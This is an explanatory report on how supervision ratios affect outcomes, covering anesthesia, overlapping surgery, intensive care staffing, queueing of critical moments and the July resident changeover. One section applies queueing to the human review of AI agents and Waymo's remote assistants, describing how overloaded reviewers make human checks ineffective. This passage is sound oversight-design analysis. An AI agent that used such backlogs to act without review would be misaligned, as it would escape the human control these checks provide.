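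The 48,555 patients whose anesthesiologist had no other operation allow a partial check on the matching. The most fragile patients often get undivided attention, so if the matching had failed badly, this group should have done worse than the baseline. According to the University of Michigan, 5.19 percent of all patients died or had a major complication. If that figure is the average of the four groups weighted by size, the rate at 1:1 was about 4.8 percent, slightly below the baseline of 5.06 percent. This estimate is rough because it relies on rounded figures, some of which may include adjustments, so it can indicate only the direction of the difference. A lower rate at 1:1 is what we would expect if the matching worked, and it is what the case against thin supervision predicts.

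Confounding from wider staff shortages is a greater threat. An anesthesiologist may be covering four rooms because the hospital is short of people that day, and it may then be short of recovery nurses and surgical staff too. Harm from all of these shortages would then look like harm from the ratio. By a standard formula, an unmeasured factor could produce the whole 14 percent increase in the thinnest group if it was about one and a half times as common among those patients and raised the risk of a bad outcome by about half. The matching could conceivably have missed a factor that strong. For the 4 percent increase in the middle group, a factor about 1.2 times as common that raised the risk by about 20 percent would be enough. The rise in the thinnest group is therefore hard to dismiss, but the rise in the middle group could easily have another cause.

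The study also covers less than its size suggests. Burns and colleagues excluded nights and weekends, when fewer people are around to step in, and operations with heavy resident involvement. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* gives the cutoff for resident involvement as 25 percent. Most of the workers were therefore fully trained. Beginners presumably need more help, so thinning their supervision could do more damage. But accreditation rules limit an anesthesiologist who supervises residents to two rooms, so few hospitals could supply the data. The study also didn't examine ratios beyond 1:4.

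*JAMA Surgery* published two letters in response to the study in May 2023, both titled *Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio and Surgical Outcome*. Hermanides, Schober and Avis (2023) wrote from Amsterdam, and Niño, Raffán and Madrid (2023) wrote from Bogotá. Kheterpal, Burns and Mashour (2023) replied in the same issue. Kheterpal had already called for others to replicate the findings.

### Surgeons with two operations at once

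Surgeons sometimes divide their time between operating rooms too. *Double trouble with double-booking* (Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit, 2022) describes overlapping surgery, in which a senior surgeon completes the critical parts of one operation while junior surgeons start the less critical parts of another. The senior surgeon then moves to the second patient. This changes the supervision ratio from 1:1 to 1:2 for part of each operation. The paper lists dangers that a US Senate report identified, including surgeons who could not return to the first operation when called and surgeons who arrived late while the patient lay under anesthesia.

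Sun and colleagues (2019) studied 66,430 operations and found no significant difference overall between patients whose surgery overlapped with another operation and those whose surgery did not. Among high-risk patients, however, 5.8 percent died after overlapping surgery, compared with 4.7 percent after other surgery. If overlap caused the difference, it led to about one additional death for every 90 overlapping operations on high-risk patients.

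A subgroup result in a study with no overall effect deserves some suspicion because it may be due to chance. This one is more believable than most because high-risk patients are the obvious group to check first. A frail patient is less likely than a healthy one to tolerate a few minutes' delay before the senior surgeon arrives. Still, Kerlin and colleagues found no benefit even among their sickest patients.

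Research on overlapping orthopedic surgery has had mixed results. Among the studies that Pandit and colleagues cite, Ravi and colleagues (2018) reported more complications when hip surgery overlapped with another operation. Zachwieja and colleagues (2020) found no worse outcomes in overlapping hip and knee replacements, and Murphy and colleagues (2019) found none in planned knee replacements. Planned joint replacements are fairly standardized, and surgeons can postpone them if the patient is unwell, so they are a favorable setting for overlapping surgery.

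Broken hips are a harder case because the patients are often frail and cannot wait long for surgery. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* compares 8,309 supervised operations by residents with 3,056 unsupervised ones. Before adjustment, 11.5 percent of patients died after unsupervised operations and 12.9 percent after supervised ones. After adjustment, the difference disappeared, with a hazard ratio of 1.01, where 1 means an equal risk of death. The most likely explanation is that unsupervised residents got the easier patients, which is confounding by indication again.

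This is weaker evidence than it first appears that supervision makes little difference even for frail patients, because the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.16 and so includes the possibility of 16 percent more deaths without supervision. Burns and colleagues found a 14 percent increase in bad outcomes at the thinnest coverage. The two studies measured different things, but the null result in hip fractures does not exclude an effect of that size.

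All these comparisons share a gap that Lynde, Mlaver and colleagues pointed out in *Comment on Impact of the Percentage of Overlapping Surgery on Patient Outcomes* (2023), their response to a study of 87,000 operations. The study had data on how much operations overlapped, but not on what happened during the overlap, how difficult it was, or how experienced the person doing it was. A resident about to graduate who closes a wound alone and a beginner who struggles with a difficult opening can produce the same percentage of overlap. Averaging the two could hide harm in the second case.

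Overlap saves the senior surgeon's time, but it may not let a hospital complete more operations. Pandit and colleagues imagine two operating rooms open for eight hours, with operations of 90 minutes and 30 minutes between them to clean and prepare. If each room has its own surgeon, each completes four operations, for a total of eight. With overlap, one senior surgeon covers both rooms and the total is still eight, because every operation and every cleaning takes as long as before. In three studies they reviewed, hospitals completed between 17 and 43 percent fewer operations with overlap than two separate lists would have produced. A hospital with no shortage of senior surgeons therefore has little reason to accept even a small added risk.

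### Patients per intensivist

In *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient-to-Intensivist Ratios With Hospital Mortality*, Gershengorn, Harrison and colleagues (2017) studied 49,686 adults in 94 British intensive care units. They measured how thinly attending intensivists were spread by counting the patients each one cared for during the day and averaging that count over each patient's stay.

After adjustment for risk, deaths followed a U-shaped curve, with the fewest at 7.5 patients per intensivist. The typical British unit had slightly more, at 8.5. Opponents of thin supervision would expect the rise in deaths above 7.5 patients. Thomasian, Gershengorn and Wunsch (2026), in *The intensive care unit balancing act*, note that doctors on rounds spend less time on the patients they see last, and that even a simple case adds paperwork and calls to the family.

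The left side needs a different explanation, since few people think that giving doctors more time per patient causes deaths. Thomasian and colleagues suggest that intensivists who see few patients may lose skill from lack of practice. *What is the optimal patient intensivist ratio* reports that the 2017 team also suspected that intensivists with few patients had duties outside the unit, in which case the attending was often elsewhere despite the low ratio on paper. Confounding by indication could also contribute, if hospitals gave more intensivists to the units with the highest-risk patients and the adjustment did not fully correct for it. The same bias would flatten the right side and make heavy loads look safer than they are.

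In a commentary on the study, Viglianti and Iwashyna noted that mortality rose little further above 12 patients per intensivist. They speculated that other staff took over some of the work.

Studies from other countries have mostly not reproduced the curve. In the United States, Gershengorn, Anesi and colleagues found no link between patient-to-clinician ratios and mortality among 45,036 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure (*Association of ICU patient to clinician ratios with mortality*). *Infection Prevention and Control Strategies According to the Type of Multidrug-Resistant Bacteria*, a review, describes a French study by Neuraz and colleagues (2015) that found a much larger effect and an American one by Kahn and colleagues (2023) that found none. *The impact of changes in intensive care organization on patient outcome* summarizes an older study by Dara and colleagues, which compared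 four periods with different numbers of beds per intensivist.

| Setting | Patients or beds per doctor | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 94 units | Typically 8.5 | Lowest at 7.5, higher on both sides |
| France | More than 14, compared with fewer than 8 | About twice as many per shift |
| Australia and New Zealand | Typically 10.1 | No link |
| United States, 27 units | 9.3 on average | No link |
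| United States, 29 units | 11.8 on average | No link |
| Dara and colleagues | 7.5, 9.5, 12 and 15 beds | No difference, but longer stays at 15 |

The French researchers looked at deaths shift by shift, which may help explain why they found a larger effect. Kahn and colleagues criticized earlier work for averaging the ratio over a patient's stay. A patient who spends one day under an intensivist with 16 patients and four days under one with 7 has an average of 8.8, which looks ordinary. But Kahn and colleagues still found no link in their data, so averaging cannot fully explain the null results.

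Thomasian and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between countries. British intensive care patients tend to be sicker, so a British intensivist may reach the limit sooner. Units elsewhere may also have more residents and other staff to share the load. In Australia and New Zealand, the middle half of units ranged from 6.0 to 11.4 beds per intensivist and from 2.2 to 4.9 patients per doctor of any kind. Patients per doctor varied more in proportion, although Thomasian and colleagues call that figure more consistent. The top of its range is 2.2 times the bottom, compared with 1.9 times for beds per intensivist. Other doctors may still make up for an intensivist who covers many beds, but these figures are weak evidence that they do.

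Patients per intensivist is also a poor measure of the supervision ratio. Two units that each have one intensivist and ten patients score the same, even if one has two residents and the other has five. The unit with five residents has thinner supervision but a lighter caseload for each resident, and it may well be safer. These studies mostly measure the attending's workload. They provide some support, mainly from Britain and France, for the idea that an overstretched attending is dangerous, but they cannot be used to determine how many residents one attending can safely supervise.

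### A threshold or a slope

A hospital would like to find a threshold, a number of rooms per supervisor up to which thinner supervision does not harm patients. If every added room does some harm, the hospital has to decide how much it will accept.

The operating-room figures suggest that risk rises gradually as supervision thins. The rate of bad outcomes was 0.19 percentage points higher in the middle group than at the baseline, and another 0.50 points higher in the thinnest group. Risk might therefore climb faster once an anesthesiologist has more than three rooms. A steady rise would have given the middle group a rate of about 5.4 percent instead of 5.25, but a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a gap of this size could well be due to chance.

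Averaging makes any threshold hard to see. Suppose covering three rooms is perfectly safe and covering four is not. An operation that spends 30 percent of its time at 1:4 and the rest at 1:2 averages 2.6, which puts it in the middle group. Enough such operations would raise that group's rate slightly and make a sharp threshold look like a gradual increase. An average also weights every minute equally, though the minutes when two patients need the anesthesiologist at once probably matter most. The British intensive care curve doesn't help distinguish a threshold from a gradual increase, because it falls, rises and then levels off.

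The most reasonable reading is that harm to patients rises gradually as each supervisor covers more rooms, and may rise faster beyond three. Hospitals can still set a sensible limit, because each extra room saves less of the supervisor's time than the one before. To illustrate, we can assume 1,000 two-hour operations, with each group at the middle of its range of rooms per supervisor, and that this ratio caused all the differences between groups.

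| Change in average coverage | Anesthesiologist hours saved | Extra patients harmed | Hours saved per extra patient harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1.5 to 2.5 operations | 533 | 1.9 | about 280 |
| From 2.5 to 3.5 operations | 229 | 5.0 | about 46 |

The second step saves less than half as much time as the first and harms more than twice as many patients. If harm actually rises linearly, each step harms about 3.5 patients, but the hours saved per patient harmed still fall from about 150 to 66. A hospital could therefore reasonably accept the first step and refuse the second, even if there is no threshold between them where harm jumps. Going from 1:4 to 1:8 would save another 250 hours, but none of these studies measured how many patients that would harm.

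## The view that timing matters more than the ratio

An anesthesiologist who covers three rooms can be in only one at a time, so if two patients need the anesthesiologist at the same time, one goes without. Two departments with the same 1:3 ratio can differ widely in how often this happens. Operations researchers, who study staffing and queues mathematically, therefore consider the average ratio a poor guide. They want to know how long critical moments last, how often they occur and whether they tend to coincide.

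Factories have the same problem when one of an operator's machines stops while the operator is still repairing another. Gurevich, Hadad and Keren's *Calculation of the steady state waiting time distribution* models identical machines that need service at random times and whose product is ruined if service is delayed past a set limit. Patients also have limits on how long they can safely wait, and some of these are much shorter than others.

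### How often two workers need the supervisor at once

Suppose that each of N workers needs the supervisor 5 percent of the time, independently of the others. At a given moment, the chance that nobody needs the supervisor is 0.95^N, and the chance that exactly one worker does is N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N−1). In all other cases, at least two workers need the supervisor at once:

P(two or more) = 1 − 0.95^N − N × 0.05 × 0.95^(N−1)

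| Workers | Chance that two or more need the supervisor | Share of the supervisor's time they need |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 15% |
| 10 | 8.6% | 50% |
| 20 | 26% | 100% |

Going from three workers to ten roughly triples the demand on the supervisor's time but makes an overlap twelve times as likely, because the number of pairs of workers rises from three to 45. With 20 workers, the supervisor has no spare time to clear a backlog.

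A chance of 0.7 percent amounts to about four minutes of overlap in a ten-hour day. Those minutes may come as one long wait every few days or as several brief waits every day. The next table keeps the three workers and the 5 percent, or 30 minutes a day for each worker, and changes only how those 30 minutes are divided.

| Each worker's critical moments | Days with at least one overlap | Typical length of an overlap |
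|---|---|---|
| One of 30 minutes | about 28% | 15 minutes |
| Three of 10 minutes | about 60% | 5 minutes |
| Thirty of 1 minute | nearly all | 30 seconds |

A hospital that counted only the days with an overlap would rank the last arrangement worst, even though it has the shortest waits. The best-known studies of anesthesia supervision count days this way, so their headline percentages sound more alarming than they are.

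### A simulation and a year of records

Paoletti and Marty (2007) used data from several French hospitals to simulate working days in surgical suites of 2 to 18 rooms, and counted the days with at least one supervision lapse. According to Epstein and Dexter, the risk of such a lapse at a ratio of 1:2 ranged from 14 to 87 percent.

The ratio was the same throughout that range; only the length of the operations and the number of rooms varied. In a suite of two rooms, the risk was 87 percent if surgeons did only short operations and 40 percent if they did only long ones. With short operations, more patients go to sleep and wake up in a day, so there are more critical moments. The risk was lower in larger suites because more colleagues could step in. With ten rooms, it fell close to the bottom of the range for long operations, but only to 74 percent for short ones. An administrator who knew only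 that a department worked at 1:2 could not have said whether lapses were rare or almost daily.

The ratio still mattered, since the risk rose markedly at 1:3. But these days were simulated, so Epstein and Dexter checked whether real days looked the same. They counted how many rooms were in a critical moment each minute, using 15,656 anesthesia records from a year of weekdays in 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital. They assumed that any free anesthesiologist could step into any room. A lapse occurred if the rooms in a critical moment outnumbered the anesthesiologists for at least five minutes. At 1:2, the 24 rooms would have 12 anesthesiologists, so a lapse required at least 13 rooms to be in a critical moment at the same time.

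That happened on 35 percent of days. At 1:3, with eight anesthesiologists, there would have been a lapse on 99 percent of days.

Chance alone can't explain these figures. If each of the 24 rooms independently needed an anesthesiologist for an average of one hour in a ten-hour day, more than eight rooms would need one at once for only about 12 seconds a day on average. In the records, that many rooms needed one at once for at least five minutes on nearly every day.

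The rooms opened in groups, some at 6:30 and others at 7:30, so they were not independent. On at least 96 percent of days, the busiest minute for critical moments came at or before 8 a.m. A first patient took 22 minutes on average from entering the room to being ready for the surgical team. That is about 5 percent of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the same share as in the worked example. But if one anesthesiologist has three rooms that all open at 7:30, an overlap is certain. If no colleague is free to help, the second patient waits about 22 minutes and the third about 44.

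To see how much the morning accounted for, Epstein and Dexter removed all critical moments up to 8 a.m. and counted again.

| Days with at least one lapse | 1:2 | 1:3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole day | 35% | 99% |
| After 8 a.m., ignoring staff breaks | 0% | 14% |
| After 8 a.m., if the same staff also cover breaks | 2% | 62% |

At 1:2, practically the whole problem occurred at the start of the day. At 1:3, much of it still did, but lunch became a second bottleneck because someone has to relieve the nurse anesthetists. A hospital could hire more nurse anesthetists to cover the breaks, but Epstein and Dexter point out that this would reduce the savings from having fewer anesthesiologists. The table supports the view that timing matters, but it also shows that a department at 1:2 can handle lunch breaks that would create a bottleneck at 1:3.

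### Lapses or mere delays

In a letter to the journal, Abouleish and Stead, of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) committee on practice management, objected to the study's use of the word "lapses". They argued that the study had found only potential overlaps and that the researchers "did not study what actually happened". An anesthesiologist might have delayed one case until it was safe to start, or sent a colleague. Abouleish and Stead also thought the records missed a good deal of supervision, such as phone calls and conversations during rounds.

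Cohen and colleagues, writing for the society's officers, added that the study had combined two very different events: a patient waiting a few minutes to go to sleep because the anesthesiologist is next door, which at most inconveniences the surgeon, and a patient's blood pressure collapsing when nobody can come, which puts the patient in danger. They also said that the definitions of a critical moment were too broad, and that anesthesiologists already decide every day which cases to start first, even where the printed schedule has every room opening at once.

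Epstein and Dexter conceded that most lapses would be delays, and said they had written about late starts for that reason. They had also measured emergencies separately, and found that physiological events, such as a dangerously low blood pressure or oxygen level, made up 14.7 percent of the critical minutes. The rest were tasks that a department could anticipate, such as putting patients to sleep. Their definition of a critical minute also excluded many problems that would bring an anesthesiologist to the room. For example, a blood pressure of 220/140 for 20 minutes did not count if the surgeon had booked the operation for only an hour.

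The 35 percent measures how often an anesthesiologist would have had to choose between patients. In most cases one of them could safely have waited, so the society was right that the figure isn't a rate of failed care. But the society also argued that anesthesiologists already stagger their cases informally. That supports the operations researchers more than it refutes them, because it means that good departments stay safe by managing the timing. Emergencies still took up about one in seven critical minutes. Neither side reported how often an emergency came while every anesthesiologist was busy, which is the number that matters most for patients.

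Other evidence gives some reason to doubt that the morning rush does much harm. Epstein and Dexter cite a study by Wright and colleagues in which operations that started after 3 p.m. had the highest proportion of adverse events. If a shortage of anesthesiologists at 7:30 were a major cause of injury, the early cases should have had the highest proportion instead. Tired staff or sicker patients may explain the afternoon figures, so this argument is weak.

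Studies that use average ratios, as Burns and colleagues did, can't settle the matter because an average does not show how often two patients needed the same attending at once. Posner and Freund (1999), in *Trends in Quality of Anesthesia Care Associated with Changing Staffing Patterns*, followed a Seattle hospital for six years, during which the monthly average ranged from 1.6 to 2.2 cases per attending. Injuries fell from 134 per 10,000 cases in the least productive months to 38 in the most productive, when attendings also covered more rooms. Incidents that did no harm rose from 36 to 92. Other improvements could explain the fall in injuries, since the most productive months came mostly in the later years, and the figures depended on staff reporting their own mistakes.

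*Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* describes a Nigerian teaching hospital that set up a team of four to answer urgent calls from its wards. In seven months the wards called 95 times. Nobody came to 11 of those calls, and the full team never came to any. The first responder took 13 minutes on average to arrive. Staff who missed a call said they had been busy with other clinical work. That explanation is convenient for them, but it is also what one would expect when every team member has other duties.

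### Staggering, pooling and a spare supervisor

If overlaps are the problem, a department can reduce them without changing its ratio, most simply by staggering the start times. An anesthesiologist with three rooms could open them at 7:30, 7:52 and 8:14, and on an average morning each patient would be ready for surgery before the next one needed attention. The third room would start 44 minutes late. Epstein and Dexter argue that the department loses nothing if it delays the rooms that would have finished early anyway, though some surgeons will dislike it.

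Departments can also pool their supervisors, so that each anesthesiologist helps in any room instead of only their own. Epstein and Dexter illustrate this with two anesthesiologists, Smith and Jones, who have three rooms each. At 7:30, two of Smith's patients are ready to go to sleep, and Jones, who is free, takes one of them. At 8:35, Jones is treating a patient who is short of oxygen and Smith is waking another of Jones's patients, so a third patient who is ready has to wait.

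The formula for overlaps extends to the six rooms, each of which again needs an anesthesiologist 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| Staffing for six rooms | Ratio | Time with a patient waiting, per ten-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| Two anesthesiologists, each kept to three rooms | 1:3 | 8.7 minutes |
| Three anesthesiologists, each kept to two rooms | 1:2 | 4.5 minutes |
| Two who cover for each other | 1:3 | 1.3 minutes |
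| Two who cover for each other, plus a spare | 1:2 | 3 seconds |

Two anesthesiologists who help each other leave patients waiting for less time than three who don't, even though their ratio is thinner. This is the best argument for the view that the ratio is secondary. A spare anesthesiologist, called a floater, has no assigned rooms and helps wherever two needs arise at once. The last row of the table has the same number of doctors as the second but almost no waiting.

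Pooling helps much less when all the rooms start at once. If all six rooms open at 7:30, two anesthesiologists can attend two patients and a spare can attend a third, which leaves three waiting. Real departments fall somewhere in between. For 24 rooms at 1:2, the French simulation implied that one floater would cut the days with a lapse from about a third to 12 percent. In the Philadelphia records, getting to 12 percent required a ratio of 1:1.7, or about two extra anesthesiologists. University departments can also bring in extra anesthesiologists for the first hour and then release them to research or administration.

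Pooling also treats supervisors as interchangeable. Epstein and Dexter admit that a substitute may give worse care to a complicated patient whose treatment the first anesthesiologist has already discussed at length, and that some anesthesiologists don't feel qualified to perform certain nerve blocks. They didn't adjust their count of lapses for this, so in a department where colleagues can't freely replace one another, lapses would occur on more than 35 percent of days at 1:2.

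### How long a request can wait

An overlap does harm only if someone waits too long. *A simulation model for determining the optimal size of emergency* applies this to night surgery at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. Surgeons and operating-room staff set the longest time an emergency patient could safely wait. In the simulation, cutting the staff in the building from nine people to five raised the share of patients treated too late by only 2.5 percent, although the hospital had to call in many more nurses from home.

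The same reasoning applies to AI agents that stop to ask a person for a decision. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives the example of two coding agents that both pause because they need the same person at once. A question that one agent could have settled alone may then delay one that only the person can answer.

*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, turns this into a staffing rule. It uses a standard queueing formula to estimate how long a request will wait for a human operator, and compares that wait with how long the agent's action can still be undone. If the expected wait is longer, the human check is ineffective, and the organization has to add operators, send them fewer requests or block the action.

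Comparing averages is too lenient, though. Suppose ten agents each ask one question every 100 minutes on average, and the person takes an average of five minutes to answer. Each agent then needs the person 5 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. The formula gives an average wait of five minutes, so this arrangement passes the test if actions can be undone for ten minutes. But about 18 percent of requests wait longer than that. As a backstop, *SARC* treats an action as refused when no operator can review it in time, which protects against unreviewed actions but also stops some good ones.

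With 20 such agents, answering questions takes up all of the person's time, and the predicted wait grows without limit. In practice, an agent that has paused asks nothing more, so the queue can never exceed 20. The overload instead leaves agents idle, much like the machines in a factory.

### One event that reaches every worker

The queueing formula in *SARC* assumes that requests arrive independently. A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed that this assumption can fail badly for automated systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, employs staff to respond to its cars' requests for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000, a ratio of roughly 1:43. They do not watch the cars continuously, so the system works only if few cars need help at once.

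The power cut turned off traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for a response.

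In a later, fuller account to California's regulators, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual volume, and at about 5:55 the company suspended its service. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, not all of them because of dark signals. More than 96 percent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

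SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must be a count of stops, since only 829 cars were there. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. An average wait would hide these delays, because most stops did little harm and only a few blocked emergency crews.

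Stanford CIS, a center for the study of law and technology, noted that some stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the street might require freeing particular cars first. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive could spend time on a car that another is still blocking.

Staggering would not have helped here because the power cut was unplanned, and a few spare assistants would not have helped much because it stopped cars all over the city. Waymo instead reduced the number of requests. A sudden rise in requests now sets off an alert, and Waymo can mark an area as having lost power, which lets the cars cross dark intersections with fewer confirmations. That change should prevent a similar backlog, but it removes some of the human checks, so its safety depends on how often those checks had caught a mistake.

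Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Waymo, answered a senator's questions about their remote staff, but that none disclosed how often those staff intervene. Without that figure, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether one person for 43 cars leaves a comfortable margin or almost none.

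## Does a less experienced workforce need closer supervision? Evidence from the July changeover

The studies so far mostly compared different amounts of supervision over similar workers. The yearly July changeover at American teaching hospitals varies the workers' experience instead. The most senior residents leave, new medical graduates arrive as interns, and everyone in between moves up a level, while the attendings, nurses and mix of patients stay much the same. This is a natural experiment because the calendar decides when the staff changes. If errors rise in July, supervision did not fully make up for the lost experience.

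The loss of experience is abrupt. *Cohort Turnover and Productivity* (Huckman and Barro, 2005) reports that a hospital usually completes the changeover in two or three weeks, and that a new intern may take on the responsibilities of someone who had a full year's experience. Doctors joke that nobody should get sick in July. In a skeptical essay, *The July Effect That Wasn't*, Mark argues that for years doctors believed in the danger mainly because it felt obviously true.

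The changeover also removes people who know the hospital. *July Effect*, a research review by Young, Ranji and colleagues (2011), describes Haller and colleagues' study of anesthesia trainees, which found that undesirable events were as common among fifth-year trainees who were new to the hospital as among interns. A July rise in errors could therefore come from trainees not knowing where things are or whom to call, as well as from not knowing enough medicine.

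### Separating the changeover from the season

More hospital patients die in winter than in summer, whoever treats them, so comparing July with January could make new interns appear to reduce deaths. Researchers account for this with a method called difference-in-differences, which uses hospitals without residents as a comparison. The numbers below are invented.

| Deaths per 1,000 admissions | April–May | July–August | Change |
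|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching hospitals | 30 | 29 | −1 |
| Non-teaching hospitals | 27 | 24 | −3 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +2 |

The death rate fell in both groups, but by less in the teaching hospitals. If the season alone would have lowered the teaching hospitals' rate by 3 as well, to 27, the changeover caused 2 extra deaths per 1,000. Nobody working in those hospitals would have noticed the extra deaths, because the death rate there went down.

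The method assumes that the two groups' death rates, which can differ, would have changed by the same amount without the changeover. Nobody can test this assumption directly. It would fail if, for example, teaching hospitals received more of the people seriously injured in summer road accidents.

### Evidence that deaths rise

Huckman and Barro applied the method to roughly 700 hospitals a year from 1993 to 2001. They compared April and May with July and August, and kept June separate because many hospitals begin the changeover then. In major teaching hospitals, which had at least one resident for every four beds, the risk-adjusted death rate rose by 0.122 percentage points relative to non-teaching hospitals. That is 4.3 percent of their average rate, or about one extra death per 820 admissions. Teaching hospitals with fewer residents per bed had no significant rise in deaths. Patients stayed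 slightly longer in both kinds of teaching hospital.

The two economists also checked whether healthier patients were avoiding teaching hospitals in July, which would leave a sicker group behind. Admissions did not fall relative to other hospitals, and the share of patients transferred from elsewhere didn't change. The rise in deaths was 7.3 percent among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, and 3.4 percent among everyone else. Residents treat Medicaid patients more often, so one would expect a larger rise in that group if residents were the cause, although the gap could be due to chance.

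Most other studies found no rise in deaths. In Young and colleagues' review, only 6 of the 27 studies that examined deaths reported one. But those 6 included 5 of the 11 better-designed studies and only 1 of the 16 weaker ones. Young and colleagues calculated that detecting a 10 percent rise in deaths takes about 48,000 patients. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the rise, so detecting a 4.3 percent rise would take about 260,000. Many of the studies that found no rise had little chance of detecting one that small.

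Phillips and Barker (2010) examined fatal medication errors, which are a much more direct measure of residents' mistakes than deaths from all causes. *Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety* describes the study as covering more than 60 million death certificates. Fatal medication errors spiked in July, and the spike was linked to teaching hospitals. The effect sizes in Young and colleagues' review imply an increase of between 4.3 and 12 percent. Phillips and Barker did not adjust for differences between patients, and death certificates record only the errors that somebody recognized and wrote down.

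Some evidence suggests that the harm falls mainly on patients in the most danger. *July effect in hospitalized cirrhosis patients* (Celdir, Wehby and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of heart-attack patients. Jena and colleagues (2013) found a small but significant July increase in deaths among high-risk patients, while Patlolla and colleagues (2023) found no July effect among heart-attack patients in general over 18 years. The two results are compatible, because a new resident's slow decision could kill an unstable patient but make no difference to a stable one.

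### The English changeover in August

New doctors in England start work on the first Wednesday of August. *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work* (Jen, Bottle and colleagues, 2009) compared emergency patients admitted that day with those admitted on the last Wednesday of July, following each group for a week. It covered 299,741 admissions over nine years. After adjustment, the odds of death were 6 percent higher in the August group (confidence interval 0 to 13 percent). They were 8 percent higher for medical patients, with no rise for surgical or cancer patients.

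The two dates are close enough that the season should have little effect on the comparison. But every hospital in the study changed its staff on the same day, so there was no comparison group. The difference in deaths was also small. There were 2,227 among the August patients and 2,182 among the July patients, a difference of 45, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 66.

Hospitals also had about 4,000 fewer admissions on the August Wednesdays. Jen and colleagues could not explain this, but noted that how readily doctors admit patients may depend on how confident they are. If the missing patients were mild cases who would have survived, adding them back would cut the unadjusted rise in the death rate from about 5 percent to 2 percent.

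Since 2012, new British medical graduates have had to shadow the doctor they are replacing for at least four days. *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality* (Balinskaite, Bottle and Aylin, 2021) used admissions from 2003 to 2019 and found no significant change in the odds of death for patients admitted on the August Wednesday when new doctors start. Four days can teach someone a ward's routines but not much medicine, so the study partly tested whether unfamiliarity with the hospital causes deaths. The test was weak because there was so little excess mortality for shadowing to remove.

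### Recent studies that found no rise

Celdir and colleagues compared May with July across 101,889 admissions of patients with cirrhosis, a severe scarring of the liver, at American teaching and non-teaching hospitals from 2016 to 2019. The difference-in-differences estimate for death was an odds ratio of 1.01. For patients with severe complications it was 0.87 (0.72 to 1.06), the opposite of what one would expect if new residents were most dangerous to the sickest patients.

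However, any hospital with an accredited residency program could meet their definition of a teaching hospital. Huckman and Barro had found no rise in deaths at hospitals with few residents, so including those hospitals would dilute any effect confined to hospitals with many residents.

Stays in teaching hospitals did lengthen relative to those in non-teaching hospitals, by 3 percent overall. For patients with severe complications, Celdir and colleagues report a relative increase of 19 percent, but their own figures imply about 9 percent, since stays became 7 percent shorter in non-teaching hospitals and 1 percent longer in teaching hospitals. Even the 9 percent estimate depends on the assumption that stays in teaching hospitals would otherwise have shortened too.

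Adenusi, Asifat and colleagues (2026), in *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect*, compared patients treated for bleeding in the upper digestive tract in May and June with those treated in July and August. The odds ratio for death was 1.10 (0.86 to 1.40). They conclude that resident turnover does not add to the risk of death, but these figures can't support that conclusion. Their best estimate is a rise more than twice as large as the one Huckman and Barro found, and the interval extends to a 40 percent increase in the odds. They also studied only teaching hospitals, with no others for comparison, and counted June as part of the period before the changeover.

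| Study | Periods compared | Comparison hospitals | Change in deaths or odds of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huckman and Barro, major teaching hospitals | April–May and July–August | Yes | +4.3% (P < 0.01) |
| Jen and colleagues, emergency patients | Last Wednesday of July and first of August | No | +6% (0 to +13%) |
| Celdir and colleagues, cirrhosis | May and July | Yes | +1% (−12 to +16%) |
| Adenusi and colleagues, digestive bleeding | May–June and July–August | No | +10% (−14 to +40%) |

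Every interval in the table includes a rise of 5 percent, so the recent null results do not contradict the older positive ones. *Influence of Admission Time on Health Care Quality and Utilization* (Liu, Kung and colleagues, 2021) also found no July rise in deaths among stroke patients in Taiwan, but only 2,016 of its patients arrived in July. A meta-analysis by Zogg and colleagues, which Adenusi and colleagues cite, found no July effect on major adverse outcomes. This is a more serious challenge to the older results because pooling many studies reduces the problem of small samples.

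The effect may also have shrunk since the 1990s. *A Nationwide Study of the “July Effect” Concerning Postpartum Hemorrhage* (Shahin, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of 628,414 births in Washington State. That study found a small July excess of complications before July 2003, when new limits on residents' hours took effect, and no significant difference between teaching and non-teaching hospitals afterwards. There is fairly good evidence for a rise of a few percent in deaths across major teaching hospitals as a group in the period that Huckman and Barro studied, but it is uncertain whether the rise persists.

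### When supervisors watch more closely

Attendings know that the new residents are coming and may watch them more closely in July. A study could then find no extra harm even though the residents make many more mistakes. Here is an example, again with invented numbers.

| Per 1,000 patient-days | June | July, same supervision | July, closer supervision | October, supervision back to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
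| Errors that residents make | 100 | 130 | 130 | 115 |
| Share that supervisors catch | 60% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Errors that reach patients | 40 | 52 | 39 | 46 |

In a hospital that tightened its supervision in July, a researcher would find 40 errors reaching patients in June and 39 in July. This could mean that inexperience is harmless, or that it is dangerous and the attendings compensated for it. The two explanations have opposite implications for a hospital considering less supervision in July, but the count of errors that reached patients is consistent with both.

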